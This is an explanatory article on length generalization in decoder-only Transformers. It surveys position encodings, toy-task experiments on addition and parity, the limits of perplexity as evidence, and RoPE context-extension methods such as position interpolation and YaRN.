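# Length Generalization in Decoder-Only Transformers: Why It Matters and What Training-Context Limits Cost

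## What is length generalization, and who needs it?

Length generalization, also called length extrapolation, is the ability of a sequence model, such as a language model, to do as well on sequences longer than any in its training as on sequences of familiar length. It matters because developers train language models on text of limited length, and people then give those models longer text or ask them to write it. Most current language models are decoder-only Transformers, and *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) describes poor extrapolation as ubiquitous across the most widely used designs, including Transformers.

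### How a decoder-only Transformer reads and writes

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each of which may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The count varies with the language and the model, and even a space before a word can change how the software splits it.

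Developers split or pack a large body of text into training sequences, and the model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, a task called next-token prediction. A sequence of a thousand tokens gives the model about a thousand predictions to make, the first with almost no context and the last with nearly the whole sequence. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that the model cannot condition a prediction on text in a different training sequence. Sequence length therefore limits the distance over which the model can practice relating one token to another.

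Attention is the operation that relates them. For every token the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position *t*, it multiplies that token's query with the key of each token *i* up to and including *t*, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the result is the average of the values under those weights:

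$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. Three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each layer of a full model runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The condition *i* ≤ *t* is the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without it, training would be pointless because the model could see the token it has to predict.

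This formula doesn't limit how large *t* may be. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2023) observe in their survey, *Length Extrapolation of Transformers*, that the bare definition of a Transformer puts no limit on the length of its input. The same trained weights produce an output for ten tokens or ten million, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the output is good.

A model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to its input before predicting the next. The sequence can therefore outgrow the training length even when the prompt fits within it. For example, if a model was trained on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens and a user gives it a 3,500-token prompt, the sequence exceeds the training length after 596 tokens of answer, or about 450 words. Conversations add to the length because each answer becomes part of the input to the next turn. Reasoning models also write intermediate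 steps before they answer, and these count toward the length even if the user can't see them.

### Training length, context window and useful length

A model's "context length" can mean any of several numbers. The training length is the longest sequence used at a given stage of training. The context window is the longest sequence the model accepts in use, including both the prompt and the response. OpenAI counts input, output and reasoning tokens toward it. In Raschka's example, an application uses a model with an 8,192-token window and reserves 1,500 tokens for the answer, which leaves 6,692 for instructions, conversation history, retrieved text and the question.

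A model's context window can be far longer than its training length. Meta pretrained and post-trained Llama 4 Scout at 256,000 tokens and offered it with a window of 10 million, about forty times as long, according to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). NVIDIA lists Qwen3.5, an open-weight Chinese model, at 262,144 tokens natively and up to 1,010,000 when its position encoding is rescaled. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a window of 1 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, for Claude Fable 5.2, the top model on the firm's intelligence index.

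A third quantity, which Raschka calls the effective context length, is the range over which a model can reliably find and use information *for a particular task*. It can't be determined from either of the other two numbers. The task matters because a model may find one odd sentence anywhere in a long text and still fail to combine evidence from its beginning and end, or to follow an instruction given many thousands of tokens earlier. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the company's own documentation for the Claude models, warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot".

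Length generalization means that a model's effective length for some task exceeds its training length. A large context window is not evidence of that. Meta supports the 10-million-token figure for Llama 4 Scout with a test of retrieving a hidden fact and a measure of how well the model predicts 10 million tokens of code. Raschka notes that such retrieval tests reveal little about how well a model can summarize a long report or reason across documents. The code measure is also weak evidence, because the few hundred tokens before a given token provide much of the information needed to predict it, so a model could score fairly well while ignoring the rest.

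### The formal set-up

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) gives a testable definition of length generalization. A task is a set of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a problem and *y* its solution. A length function λ assigns a whole number to each pair, and the experimenter picks a threshold *L*. The model trains only on pairs with λ ≤ *L*, and its score on pairs with λ > *L* measures length generalization. In most of the paper's experiments, *L* was 20. Lengths were uniformly distributed from 1 to 20 in training and from 1 to 40 in testing, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly.

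The function λ can measure any sensible notion of size, including token count and depth of reasoning. One of their tasks gives a chain of assignments such as *a* = −1; *b* = −*a*; *c* = +*b* and asks for the value of one variable. The natural length here is the number of links the model has to follow.

Addition shows why length generalization matters. Kazemnejad and colleagues write each sum digit by digit, for instance 5 3 7 2 6 + 1 9 1 7, with the answer 5 5 6 4 3. Let the length λ be the number of digits in the longer number, and let the training limit *L* be 20. The schoolbook rule works at any length: add the two digits in a column and the carry, write down the last digit of the total, and carry a 1 if the total reached ten. A model that learned this rule and applied it reliably would add 40-digit numbers as easily as 20-digit ones. But a model can get every training example right without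 learning the rule. In a sum of two 20-digit numbers, the digits of any one column are 21 tokens apart. With two 21-digit numbers they are 22 apart, a distance that never occurred in training. If the model learned to look back specific numbers of tokens instead of finding the matching column, it will fail on 21-digit numbers. Failures like this do occur. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters (trainable numbers) learned 15-digit addition but could not add 20-digit numbers, though training on 30 digits did generalize to 60.

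A fresh set of 15-digit sums would have tested only whether the model copes with new examples of a familiar length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) distinguishes statistical generalization, to new samples from the same distribution, from generalization to greater lengths. A model can handle new samples perfectly and still fail completely on longer inputs.

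The addition example also mixes two difficulties, because longer sums have both token positions and distances between related tokens that were unseen in training. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, isolate the second by keeping the sequence at 256 tokens and changing only the gap between a string of tokens and the place where the model must copy it. They call the ability to handle unseen gaps distance generalization. A model that fails this test has trouble with distance even though every position is familiar, so a failure on longer sequences need not come from unfamiliar positions alone.

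Definitions also differ in how far beyond *L* a model has to go. Kazemnejad and colleagues test up to twice the training length. Yang and colleagues, in their theoretical work, require correct answers on strings of *any* length after training on strings of bounded length. A model that passes at 2*L* may fail at 10*L*, so the claim that a model "generalizes to longer sequences" means little without the ratio of test length to training length.

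### How a model represents position

The weighted average in attention doesn't depend on token order. If two earlier tokens are swapped, the last token's average within a single layer stays the same, even though 53 and 35 are different numbers. Transformers therefore usually use a position encoding. Because this encoding must also handle positions or distances beyond the training length, it is an obvious possible cause when a model fails there. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared five options.

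Absolute position embedding assigns a vector to each position and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. In the original version, the entries are sines and cosines of the position at different frequencies, which are defined for any position. GPT-3 used a learned version, a table with one trained row per position, so it has no vector for positions past the end of the table.

The scheme from Google's T5 model sorts the distances between tokens into buckets and adds a learned number, one per bucket, to the attention score. The original T5 has 32 buckets. Each distance below 16 has its own bucket, and larger distances share increasingly wide ones. All distances of 128 tokens or more share the last bucket, so a distance that never came up in training still gets a trained value.

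ALiBi (attention with linear biases) favors recent tokens by subtracting from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. Each head has its own fixed slope, and with eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. A token 100 positions back loses 50 from its score in the first head, which leaves it almost no attention weight, and about 0.4 in the last, which has little effect.

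Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. It treats the vector as a series of pairs of numbers and turns each pair at its own speed. When a query at position *t* meets a key at position *i*, the two rotations partly cancel and only the difference remains,

$$q_t^{\top}R^{(i-t)\theta}k_i ,$$

where *R* is the rotation and θ the speed, so the score depends on the tokens' contents and the distance between them. Nevermann and Gros call RoPE the industry standard for large language models.

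NoPE, the fifth option, uses no position encoding, so attention scores depend only on the product of query and key. Without a causal mask, the model would treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. With the mask, the token at position *t* averages over exactly *t* tokens, and the model can use that number to work out the position. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that one layer is enough to do this. If a head gives all visible tokens equal weight, and the value is 1 for the marker that opens the sequence and 0 for everything else, the average at position *t* is 1/*t*. NoPE did best overall in their tests on longer sequences, and Meta left position encoding out of some layers of Llama 4 to help it extrapolate.

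### Who needs longer sequences

Some of the demand comes from what people put into the prompt. Language models can learn a task from worked examples in the prompt, without further training, but a hundred examples at 300 tokens each fill 30,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues mention legal and scientific documents, elaborate prompts, and non-text data such as DNA and protein sequences, high-resolution images and video. Meta had in mind summaries of many documents at once, records of a user's activity, and reasoning over large code bases.

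The rest comes from what the model writes. Kazemnejad and colleagues count more reasoning steps and longer generated text among the benefits of a larger context, and *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same benefits two years later. The amount of output has grown a great deal since. Anthropic allows Claude Fable 5 up to 128,000 tokens of output in a single request, close to 100,000 words. A user can measure a document before submitting it, but nobody can tell beforehand how many steps a hard problem will take, or whether the model will pass its training length before it reaches an answer.

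An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading the results. The model's own output and the tool results accumulate in one sequence, so fifty steps that each return 5,000 tokens add 250,000 tokens. Anthropic handles conversations near the context limit with compaction, in which the server summarizes the earlier part and the model continues from the summary.

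Not every long task needs a long sequence. Raschka advises choosing the smallest context that still holds the evidence, and using search or summaries when only a small part of the source matters. Long sequences are most justified when this filtering would lose relationships the task depends on, such as definitions scattered across a contract or dependencies across a code base.

Developers would not need length generalization if they could train on every length that users will ever need. Kazemnejad and colleagues give two reasons why they cannot. First, training on long sequences can be extremely slow and take a great deal of memory, partly because the number of token pairs that attention compares grows with the square of the length. Second, the number of available examples drops steeply as length increases. In two collections of instruction data that they examined, the median instruction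 was far shorter than the longest. Vasylenko and colleagues report that, in practice, developers pretrain on short sequences and then continue on longer ones instead of relying on the model to extrapolate. This raises the training length but takes more time and memory, and inputs can still exceed the new length.

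## How well do decoder-only Transformers handle longer sequences?

Decoder-only Transformers usually do badly on sequences longer than those they were trained on, unless they get special help in training. In controlled experiments, models that solve nearly every problem up to their training length tend to fail well before twice that length. Small models have gone much further on a few tasks, especially addition, when researchers built the task's structure into the input or the position encoding. Results also vary a lot between training runs, even when the runs are equally accurate on the lengths seen in training.

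### Large models fine-tuned on short problems

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LaMDA, a family of decoder-only language models from Google, on two simple tasks. The parity task is to determine whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The variable assignment task is to find the final value of one variable in a short Python program, where each line sets or changes a true-or-false variable. Both tasks can be solved at any length by going through the input in order and keeping track of the current state.

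All the models, which had between 244 million and 64 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer problems. For parity, they trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits and were tested on strings of 3 to 40 bits. For variable assignment, they trained on lengths of 3 to 8 and were tested on lengths up to 19. The largest model did little better than the smallest, though it had about 260 times as many parameters.

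In a follow-up experiment, every string had 30 bits, so no token position was new at test time. Training strings contained 10 to 20 ones, and test strings contained 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% for the trained counts and no better than guessing for the others. A model that updated a running answer bit by bit would do as well on 25 ones as on 20. Anil and colleagues infer that the models instead counted the ones all at once and learned which answer went with each count, which doesn't help with counts that were absent from training.

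They then fine-tuned models to write a scratchpad, the intermediate steps that lead to the answer. For parity this is the running result after each bit, so the input 1 1 0 1 gets the scratchpad 1 0 0 1. The models still failed on longer strings. They even made mistakes in the early steps of a long problem, although they could do the same steps in a short one. Padding every example to the same number of tokens, so that the relevant bit was always at a distance seen in training, helped but did not solve the problem.

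Worked examples in the prompt did much better than fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story about a coin ("Then Ward flips", "Then Son doesn't flip") and gave a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA a few short examples that recorded heads or tails after every step. The model used the same format on problems of up to 20 steps and kept substantial accuracy. Larger models did better with this method but not with fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on prompts containing such examples, its error rate per step on the coin task stayed roughly constant as the scratchpad grew. At a constant error rate of 1% per step, a model would still get only 82% of 20-step problems and 37% of 100-step problems right.

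Combining fine-tuning with worked examples improved performance on parity, which the model could already do fairly well from a prompt, but made no difference on variable assignment, where the model started out weak.

### Five position encodings compared

All the LaMDA models used T5's position encoding, so the study could not show whether another encoding would have done better. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this in 2023 using the set-up described earlier, in which models train on lengths up to 20 and are tested on lengths up to 40. They trained each model from scratch on a single task, because no public language models differed only in their position encoding. Each model had about 107 million parameters and trained on 100,000 examples. The ten tasks included copying, reversing, sorting, addition, parity and two older benchmarks, one of which requires the model to turn commands such as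 "jump twice and run left" into a list of actions. The researchers ran each combination of task and encoding with three seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights.

Nearly all the models were close to perfect on lengths up to 20, so the encodings differed only on longer sequences. NoPE had the best average rank across the tasks, with T5's encoding close behind. ALiBi ranked in the middle. RoPE and absolute position embedding did poorly, with RoPE only marginally better.

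Although NoPE ranked first, all the standard methods failed soon after the training length. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, repeated the set-up on six of the tasks. On copying, NoPE's accuracy fell to about 20% at 1.5 times the training length. Models with sinusoidal absolute positions or RoPE showed almost no length generalization on copying, reversing or sorting.

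Shimizu and colleagues reached about 80% accuracy on copying at twice the training length by changing how they numbered the tokens. In training, they gave each sequence random fractional positions between 0 and 1, in increasing order. In testing, they spaced the tokens evenly over the same interval, so longer sequences had positions closer together but none outside the range used in training. Accuracy still declined as the inputs grew longer.

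Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether a scratchpad makes the choice of encoding unimportant. Scratchpads make sequences much longer, so the researchers lowered the training limit from 20 to 8 to avoid running out of memory. They created different formats by including or omitting five parts of each step: the digits in use, the computation, its result, the updated carry and the remaining input. Of the six mathematical and reasoning tasks, only addition benefited from a scratchpad, and it did so with every encoding. The format strongly affected performance, and the best format differed between encodings.

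### Why good perplexity can hide a failure

Before these experiments, researchers often judged position encodings by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. If a model gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the *i*-th correct token of a text with *N* tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2.5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

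Kazemnejad and colleagues measured length generalization in three larger models with 1.3 billion parameters each. They pretrained the models on 30 billion tokens, mostly code, with a training length of 1,024 tokens. Each model then predicted up to 200 tokens at the end of each unseen file, with increasing amounts of the preceding text as context. The table gives the results for files of 2,750 to 3,000 tokens.

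| Tokens of context | NoPE | ALiBi | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (training length) | 2.67 | 2.74 | 2.61 |
| 1,200 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 3.32 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 2.74 | 156 |
| 1,600 | 3.84 | 3.68 | 507 |
| 1,800 | 41.2 | 13.8 | 675 |
| 2,048 | 152 | 43.0 | 677 |

RoPE, NoPE and ALiBi perform almost equally within the training length. RoPE gets worse at 1,200 tokens and fails completely at 1,400. The results support generalization to about 1.4 times the training length for NoPE and ALiBi, although the researchers claim almost twice. ALiBi degrades more slowly than NoPE here, but NoPE ranked higher on the reasoning tasks.

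One reason for such disagreements is that perplexity averages over all tokens, so a model can score fairly well from nearby text alone, as in Meta's code test for Llama 4. Suppose that in a 1,000-token text, the model gives 990 of the correct tokens a probability of 0.5 using only the last few words, while the other ten depend on a fact from far back. If the model loses access to that fact and its probability for those ten tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.05, the perplexity of the whole text rises only from 1.99 to 2.05, even though the model's performance on a question about the fact would collapse.

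ALiBi especially benefits from this because it favors recent tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues cite work from 2023 that reproduced ALiBi's length generalization with a mask that hid every token beyond a fixed distance. Such a model can keep a steady perplexity at any length, but it can't use anything outside its window.

Exact-match scoring, which the task experiments use, is much stricter than perplexity. A model that gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right 98% of the time gets the whole answer right only 45% of the time. Very bad perplexity, like RoPE's at 1,400 tokens, is still clear evidence of failure, but good perplexity is only weak evidence that a model can use distant information.

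### Addition, and how much depends on the training run

By 2024 the best-studied task was adding long numbers. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained models with 25 million parameters on sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of sums right at 100 digits, 2.5 times the longest training length. Earlier studies had reached between 1 and 1.5 times, and Zhou and colleagues put the figure for Kazemnejad and colleagues at 1.125.

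Their method combined four changes. They wrote all numbers with the last digit first, so the model could add in the order that carrying requires. They put a letter before each digit as an index hint, so the model could match digits by letter. With the hints alone, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. They used a position encoding called FIRE, in which a small trained network converts the distance between two tokens into a number that is added to the attention score. FIRE first takes logarithms and divides the distance by the position of the current token, which keeps the network's input between 0 and 1 at any sequence length. Finally, they trained with random, increasing position numbers drawn from a range that exceeded the test lengths.

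The index hints mattered most. Without them, all four encodings in the comparison failed on longer sums, and NoPE and FIRE had trouble even within 40 digits. An error analysis found that models trained on 10 digits and tested on 11 often added digits next to the correct ones. Carrying was not the main difficulty, since errors were about as common in places without a carry. With the hints, FIRE did best, and the accuracy of the others, including NoPE, dropped visibly beyond 60 digits. This contradicts the 2023 finding that omitting positional encoding works better than using any explicit one.

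The ten runs with FIRE used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All of them reached almost zero training error and perfect accuracy on familiar lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums ranged from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Changing the order of the training examples also made a large difference, and accuracy on long sums went up and down during a single run. A developer who tests only on familiar lengths therefore can't tell which run will extrapolate. Anil and colleagues had found that changing LaMDA's learning rate or batch size barely affected its accuracy on familiar lengths but strongly affected it on longer ones.

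Model size again had little effect. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums, outperforming a model with 268 million. Longer training examples helped much more, and the gain grew faster than the training length, as the table below shows.

*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) went further by putting the same information into the position numbers. Digits with the same place value share a position number, whereas normally each token gets its own. In 653 + 049 = 2070, where the answer is written backwards, the units digits 3, 9 and 2 might all get position 8, and the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 position 7. The model no longer has to locate matching digits, and the input is half as long as with index hints. Single-layer models trained on up to 30 digits had a median accuracy above 95% on sums of up to 200 digits.

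| Longest sums in training | Index hints and FIRE: longest sums solved | Position coupling: longest sums with median accuracy above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits |

The two columns are not fully comparable. Zhou and colleagues report their best runs, while Cho and colleagues report the median of eight, which is a harder standard and suggests that coupling is more reliable. Both methods can extrapolate only up to a limit. Zhou and colleagues had 102 hint symbols, and Cho and colleagues set the highest position number so that 200 digits was the longest sum they could test. Both sampled from the whole range in training, so the symbols or positions needed for the long sums had already appeared there. Cho and colleagues also used the loss on 200-digit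 sums to choose which checkpoint (saved version) to evaluate in each run, so long examples influenced the result even though no model trained on them.

A greater limitation of position coupling is that the researcher has to know how the task works. For addition, it is obvious which digits belong together, but nobody can number the tokens of a contract or a computer program that way in advance. Position coupling does help with some other tasks, including multiplication by a two-digit number, and with scratchpads, which had failed for Anil and colleagues after fine-tuning. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments on parity with a scratchpad, using training lengths of 10 to 40 and test lengths of up to 200. Models did much worse on longer strings when the researchers replaced a variant of position coupling with other schemes.

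*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) describes ordinary Transformers as still struggling to extrapolate on binary addition without index hints. More generally, *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states that large length generalization factors remain hard to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning of position encodings and training.

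### What later experiments changed

Studies up to 2024 mostly trained one model on one task to find which encoding or format extrapolated best. Later experiments found that the result also depends on what else the model learns and how long it trains.

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small RoPE models on two or three related tasks at once. The main task was addition with reversed digits, on numbers of up to 16 digits. Models trained only on this task did not generalize to longer numbers. Models that also learned subtraction on up to 32 digits could often add numbers of up to 32 digits too. Training with a pair of simpler tasks, adding without carrying and marking where the carries fall, had the same effect. Related pairs of string and maze tasks showed it as well.

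Longer inputs alone were not enough, as addition didn't improve when the second task was merely to copy the first number of the sum. Transfer worked best when the second task's training length was between half and twice that of the main task. Even then, accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, where neither task had any training examples. The model extended addition to lengths covered in training on a similar task, but it did not learn to add numbers of arbitrary length. Results again differed between seeds and fluctuated during training.

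This experiment also reversed the ranking of RoPE and NoPE. Cai and colleagues repeated their main tests without position encoding and found much weaker transfer. NoPE's advantage in the 2023 tests therefore does not carry over to a model that learns many tasks together, as language models do. However, Nevermann and Gros found NoPE best at handling unseen distances in sequences of fixed length.

The ranking also changes with the task. Lin, Yao and colleagues, in *How Do Position Encodings Affect Length Generalization?*, gave models with 25 million parameters input-output pairs from an unknown function and asked for the output of a new input. NoPE's errors began to rise at about twice the training length. The best encoding extrapolated past eight times the training length, and ALiBi and FIRE were the most stable overall. ALiBi's preference for recent tokens did no harm, because the pairs can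 come in any order and a model can do well with only some of them. On parity, every encoding stayed near chance. Extrapolating to eight times the training length on this kind of task is weak evidence about addition, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

Vasylenko and colleagues found in 2026 that performance on longer sequences also depends on how many steps a model is trained for. They trained 400-million-parameter models on ordinary text in sequences of about 2,000 tokens, then tested them at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a model's weights small, the score peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then fell. Without it, the score peaked 55% higher, at 44,000 steps, but fell to almost half its peak by the end of training. The models were becoming too specialized in the training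 sequence length. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a model's internal values to zero during training, was the most effective remedy.

Zhou and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about addition. They found that moderate weight decay slightly improved the chance of a good run and that heavy dropout did serious damage. Differences in task, model size, and where dropout is applied may explain the disagreement. Vasylenko and colleagues show that applying dropout in the usual place, before a normalization step, shifts the model's internal values between training and use, so they moved it after that step.

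Test design has improved too. A longer problem can require symbols that the model never saw in training, so a failure may come from the new symbols rather than the length. Cai and colleagues avoided this in their maze tasks by keeping the grid at 8 by 8 and adding more connected cells. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes a similar precaution in experiments that train on sizes of 8 to 32 and test up to 256, where longer inputs contain more items but no new address symbols.

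### How far do toy tasks speak for large models?

Toy tasks are useful because the researcher knows exactly which lengths the model trained on. Nobody knows this for a large pretrained model, whose training text may include long sums, sorted lists and worked solutions. The 64-billion-parameter LaMDA also failed in the same way as much smaller models, so small size alone doesn't explain the toy results.

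However, the two kinds of experiment often measure different things. A 40-bit string is a longer *problem* than those LaMDA was fine-tuned on, but it is a very short *sequence* for a model pretrained on ordinary text. LaMDA's failure shows that it learned a shortcut from fine-tuning on short problems. RoPE's failure at 1,400 tokens after training on 1,024 is due to sequence length. When Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.3-billion-parameter models on the toy tasks, the position encodings all performed identically, because every toy problem was far shorter than the pretraining length. The ranking from the small models is therefore a poor guide to how a large model will do on problems that fit within its training length.

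Pretraining also gives models skills that models trained from scratch lack. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on reversed addition and on finding the shortest path through a maze. The model could not do the addition task before fine-tuning, and the maze symbols were new to it. Later versions generalized further on both tasks. The model had evidently learned something from ordinary text and code that helped with longer problems, much as subtraction had helped with addition. Toy experiments are therefore too pessimistic about pretrained models in at least some cases.

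Direct evidence from natural language is limited. Shimizu and colleagues trained models of about 100 million parameters on web text and tested them on seven sets of common-sense and reading questions. For each set, the training length was the median question length. Average accuracy was 35.8% on the shorter questions and 34.5% on the longer ones, and random positions raised accuracy on the longer ones to 35.8%. The gap is small, but guessing would score about 32%, since most of the sets offer four choices and the others two, so these models are too weak to show how much ability is lost at longer lengths.

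Larger models have given better results in some tests. Vasylenko and colleagues modified the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and trained it further with dropout, and the resulting model found a hidden fact in texts 64 times its training length. But finding a fact needs only one successful look-up, while parity or addition needs a correct result at every step. Results on toy tasks are most relevant to large models when every step must be correct, such as when doing long calculations or executing code.

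## Why does accuracy fall beyond the training length?

Accuracy falls for at least four reasons, which can act together. The position encoding produces values that did not occur in training. Attention spreads over more tokens, so a relevant token gets less weight. The model may have learned a method that is correct only on short inputs. Training for many steps can also fit a model so closely to one sequence length that it gets worse at others. Each cause has its own remedies, and a model can still fail on long inputs after one or two causes have been addressed.

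### Positions outside the trained range

Models with learned absolute encodings, like GPT-3, have a fixed context window because their table of position vectors has a limited number of rows. A developer could add rows, but their values would be untrained.

RoPE can rotate a query or key for any position, and the attention score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Neighboring words are as close together in a long text as in a short one, so one might expect RoPE to cope at least with nearby information. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, explain why it doesn't by writing the score at distance *s* as a sum of waves:

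$$a(s)=\sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1}A_j\cos(\theta_j s+\phi_j),\qquad \theta_j=10000^{-2j/d}$$

With RoPE, the attention score between two tokens is a sum of waves that vary with the distance between them. There is one wave for each pair of numbers that RoPE rotates, and its amplitude and phase depend on the contents of the two tokens. Training shapes this sum only at distances below the training length, and many different mixtures of waves agree within that range but diverge beyond it. Chen and colleagues fitted a curve of this form, with 64 waves as in Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, to random points at distances up to 2,048. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range, but beyond it could exceed 8,000. Softmax gives almost all the attention weight to a token with a score that high.

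This would explain why a model can fail even when the evidence is close to the question. Suppose the question is at position 3,000 and the evidence is at position 2,900. A model with a training length of 2,048 was trained on many examples of distances of 100, yet it answers wrongly. The tokens at the start of the text are more than 2,048 positions from the question, and an accidentally high score for one of them can pull attention weight away from the evidence. The curve shows only that such scores are possible, because the fitted points were random and didn't come from a real model. LLaMA's measured results are consistent with this explanation, though. Its perplexity on books was 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model's.

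*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the slowest rotations. In LLaMA, the fastest pair completes a full turn every 6.3 tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. Over the training length of 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair turns only 14 degrees, and 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn. For those pairs, a distance just past the training length gives an angle the model has not seen. The fast pairs complete many turns during training, so longer distances give them no new angles.

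### Stretching RoPE to fit longer texts

Chen and colleagues' remedy, position interpolation, squeezes the positions of a long text into the trained range. RoPE works with fractional positions, so the model can rotate the token at position *m* as if it stood at

$$m'=m\,\frac{L}{L'},$$

where *L* is the training length and *L*′ the length it has to handle. If a model with a training length of 8,192 has to read 32,768 tokens, the software divides every position by 4. Token 20,000 gets position 5,000, token 32,767 gets position 8,191.75, and no distance exceeds 8,192.

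In exchange, adjacent tokens are now a quarter of a position apart, a spacing that never occurred in training. This is a milder problem than a distance beyond the training range, because a sum of smooth waves can't change much between one whole number and the next. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the score can stray between whole numbers, about 600 times smaller than the known limit for distances in general. Both limits are worst cases, so the ratio doesn't measure how much a real model gains.

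To measure that, they extended LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. The table shows the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter model on a collection of books.

| Version of LLaMA 7B | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.20 | above 1,000 | above 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned at 8,192, positions unchanged | 7.21 | 7.69 | not measured |
| Positions interpolated to 8,192, then fine-tuned | 7.13 | 6.95 | not measured |
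| Positions interpolated to 32,768, then fine-tuned | 7.23 | 6.91 | 6.77 |

Without interpolation, more than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on longer text extended the length the model could use only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. With interpolation, 1,000 steps were enough, and after 200 the model already did better with long contexts than the original did at 2,048 tokens. Some training was still necessary, because interpolation alone lowered perplexity at 8,192 tokens from 1,000 to below 20, which is still far worse than 7.

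Position interpolation slows the rotation of every pair by the same factor, including the fast pairs that the model uses to tell neighboring tokens apart. With positions divided by 4, moving forward one token turns the fastest pair by 14 degrees instead of 57. Peng and colleagues put the practical limit at about eight times the training length, although in Chen and colleagues' tests perplexity was still improving at sixteen times.

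YaRN, Peng and colleagues' method, slows down only the pairs that need it. For each pair it compares the training length with the wavelength λ, the number of tokens in a full turn, and calculates *r* = *L*/λ, the number of turns the pair made within the training length. If *s* is the factor by which the text gets longer, the new speed is

$$\theta'=(1-\gamma)\frac{\theta}{s}+\gamma\,\theta ,$$

where γ is 0 if *r* is below 1, 1 if *r* is above 32, and rises in a straight line in between. The limits of 1 and 32 are the values that worked best for LLaMA models. In the example with 8,192 and 32,768 tokens and 64 pairs, the 26 fastest pairs keep their speed, the 14 slowest rotate at a quarter of theirs, and the other 24 fall in between.

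YaRN also sharpens attention, which helps with the spreading of attention discussed below. Together the two changes worked better than position interpolation, but the model still lost some of its ability on short text. When Peng and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B by a factor of 16, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 35.7% to 30.0% with YaRN and to 25.9% with position interpolation. Extending Llama 2, which had a training length of 4,096, by the same factor lowered its score by about one point.

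The YaRN paper reports extending Llama 2's context window by a factor of 16 and fine-tuning the model for 400 steps on sequences of about 65,000 tokens. Perplexity on long mathematical documents was 2.42 at that length and above 10 at twice that length. Raising the factor to 32 and fine-tuning for another 200 steps on the same data brought perplexity at 131,072 tokens to 2.37, so the model had extrapolated to twice the longest sequence in its training. The change of factor explains much of this result. With a factor of 32, the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions in the position encoding reach the same angles at token 131,072 as they originally did at token 4,096, which was the limit of Meta's pretraining.

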